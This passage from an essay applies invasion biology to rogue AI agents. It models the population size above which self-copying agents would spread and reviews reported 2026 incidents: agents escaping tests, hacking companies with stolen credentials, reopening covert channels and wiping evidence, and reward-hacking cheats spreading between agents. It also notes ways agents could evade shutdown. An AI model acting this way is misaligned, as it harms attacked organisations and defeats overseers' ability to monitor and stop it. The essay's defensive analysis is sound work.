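With κ = 0.5 and a removal rate of μ = 0.1, the population grows only if an attempt has more than a 20% chance of success. If defenders double the removal rate to 0.2, the required chance rises to 40%. A large group of agents may exceed the required chance when a small group of identical agents does not. The population then has a critical size below which it shrinks. This is a strong Allee effect, which can also cause a small group of insects to die out.

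To estimate that size, Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population removes a constant share of the remaining chance of failure:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of agents removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. The table also shows results for β half and twice as large.

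| Gain from collaboration (β) | Critical size if attempts need a 20% chance | Critical size if they need a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | 13,400 | 185 billion |
| 0.035 | 463 | 1.7 million |
| 0.07 | 86 | 5,200 |

Doubling the removal rate greatly increases the critical size in every row. But the critical size depends so heavily on β that nobody could set a safe limit without measuring β. A better model also lowers the critical size. If 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, it would fall from 463 to about 90 in the middle row.

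A laboratory that tested only 16 of these agents would see the population shrink by 5% per attempt and might conclude that the agents were safe. But a population of 10,000 would grow by about 4% per attempt and double in about 15 attempts. Crawley and Tanaka point out that the AI company OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published tests of groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks have included at most 16. They propose testing progressively larger groups in controlled environments before deploying them, and repeating the tests for each new model.

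They call this a "toy theory" and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near a threshold. Several assumptions favour growth. The model assumes that there are always more computers to take over and that agents share the work without getting in one another's way. It also holds the loss rate constant, although a larger population would probably be easier to notice. If the loss rate rose fast enough with population size, the population might stop growing or never start.

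The threshold would also help defenders less than it seems to. In the middle row, cutting a population of 1,000 agents to 400 would bring it below the critical size, but it would at first shrink by only about 0.2% per attempt. A small improvement in the agents' abilities could start it growing again.

### What had happened by late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to CovertSwarm, a security company, separate agents had been exchanging messages through a shared internal service. OpenAI noticed the messages only after the agents overloaded the service. It removed the messages and rebuilt the service, but within days the agents were communicating another way.

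In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents using a model from the AI company Anthropic created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that at about the same time OpenAI disclosed another case of its models hacking companies.

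Sourbut (2026) reports in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, while full escape and infiltration by AI insiders "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". On the invasion curve, the incidents so far resemble animals getting out of a cage, but they don't show a population sustaining itself outside.

Experts disagree about how soon that could change. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra of Columbia University replied that OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Misra may be right about the cause, but lax security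 can let agents escape whether or not they have aims of their own.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely soon because the most capable models need huge data centres, and few places can host them. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite show that some models could escape in principle, but not that the most capable ones could find enough hardware. A smaller model could spread more easily but would probably be less able to evade defenders.

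*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), released in November, gives more direct evidence that cheating can spread between AI agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

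Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 172 agents saw a cheat in the team's records, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better and held cheating in the networks to 12%.

The habit of cheating spread, but it may not have become established. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiment can't show whether cheating would have continued without the planted agents, because they cheated in every round of the first problem. In smaller experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never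 cheated, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

### Prevention and early detection

Prevention applies well to AI systems because developers can decide what an agent may do before they release it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an assessment similar in purpose to screening imported plants. Assessors would check whether a system can start copies of itself, pass on changes, vary, face selection and access outside resources. Developers would record each system's lineage and make agents revocable, and no agent could acquire cloud computing by itself.

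None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone may have a copy, just as many aquariums still held *Caulerpa* after divers found it in the sea. A later ban can discourage people from using the model, but officials can't know how many copies exist.

Finding rogue agents while they are few should also help, for the same reasons as with insects or weeds, but the time gained could be very short. If Crawley and Tanaka's agents need an hour per attempt, detecting them when there are 10,000 instead of 160,000 gains only about two days, compared with four years for a pest that doubles yearly. If each attempt takes a week, it gains almost a year. Nobody knows which figure is closer for real agents, and an agency needs at least a rough estimate to plan its response.

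Inspectors can look for the exit holes that longhorned beetles leave, but AI agents can be harder to detect because they may hide what they have done. Agents in the British tests destroyed evidence of their actions. Companies therefore need records that agents can't alter, and checks that don't depend on agents' own reports. Rogue agents may also look much like the many legitimate ones using the same services, so most alarms could be false.

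Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. Darwin's cabinet took two days to change the law in response to the black-striped mussel. In the model, 10,000 agents making one attempt an hour would grow to more than 140,000 in that time. Officials and cloud companies would have to agree beforehand on who can shut systems down and who pays for mistakes, as the parties to a cost-sharing deed do. Some kinds of shutdown may have to be automatic.

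### Mapping and eradication without geography

Delimitation would change the most. Crews fighting fire ants can search outward from a nest because most young queens land within 500 metres. A copied program can start next on another continent as easily as on a neighbouring machine, so finding only clean computers near the first detection would be weak evidence that it hadn't spread. The boat tracing in Darwin is a better precedent, because investigators would have to follow stolen passwords, payments and network connections from each known agent to wherever it could have gone. They might lose the trail if an agent deleted its records.

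If AI agents could start copies of themselves anywhere, their number could grow exponentially until they ran short of computers. The curve might still be S-shaped, but defenders would not see a front advancing at a steady speed, and there would be no edge to contain.

Eradication might also be harder to complete, because a single surviving program can be copied without a mate. A method that finds one copy should find all identical copies, which helps defenders, but it works less well if agents or their users alter the copies.

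Stored copies of a program resemble seeds in the soil, except that they don't necessarily stop working with age. The broomrape campaign required 12 clean years at each infestation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden copy of a dangerous program exists and, if one does, a 10% chance each year that somebody restarts it. After 12 years without a restart, there would still be a 22% chance that the copy existed. Unlike a seed, a stored program does nothing until a person or another program runs it. Defenders could therefore aim to stop every running copy and watch for new ones, even though they could never declare the program gone.

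### What could keep eradication possible

Defenders have an advantage over beetle eradication crews because capable models need expensive computers, which usually have identifiable owners. A cloud company that found 1,000 rogue agents in its data centres could stop them all at once, without needing access to anyone else's property. In Crawley and Tanaka's model with κ = 0.5, a population of any size stops growing if defenders remove half of it during each attempt.

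Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told Ortutay that agents might get around this by renting computers from another company or using hacked ones without their owners' knowledge. Their developer could then no longer switch them off. Thickstun accepts that an AI able to copy itself could reappear in countries beyond defenders' reach. The advantage would also shrink if capable models needed less hardware, because a population scattered across thousands of ordinary computers would be much harder to remove than one in a few data centres.

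The need for hardware could therefore keep eradication possible for longer than the speed of copying suggests, but only while the owners of the computers can find the agents and are willing to stop them. A cloud company might hesitate to cut off paying customers, and an AI company that reports an escape could lose business. Both have a financial reason to keep quiet, as does a grower who finds a strange insect.

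If eradication failed, defenders would have to slow the agents and protect the most important systems instead. Boudry expects something like the long contest with computer viruses, in which defenders have adapted before any virus infected every computer. He admits that feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out. The record with viruses is encouraging, but most viruses can't devise new attacks by themselves, and capable agents might. Protection would also be uneven. Ortutay reports that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against such attacks, while hospitals, schools and water treatment systems can take years to do the same.
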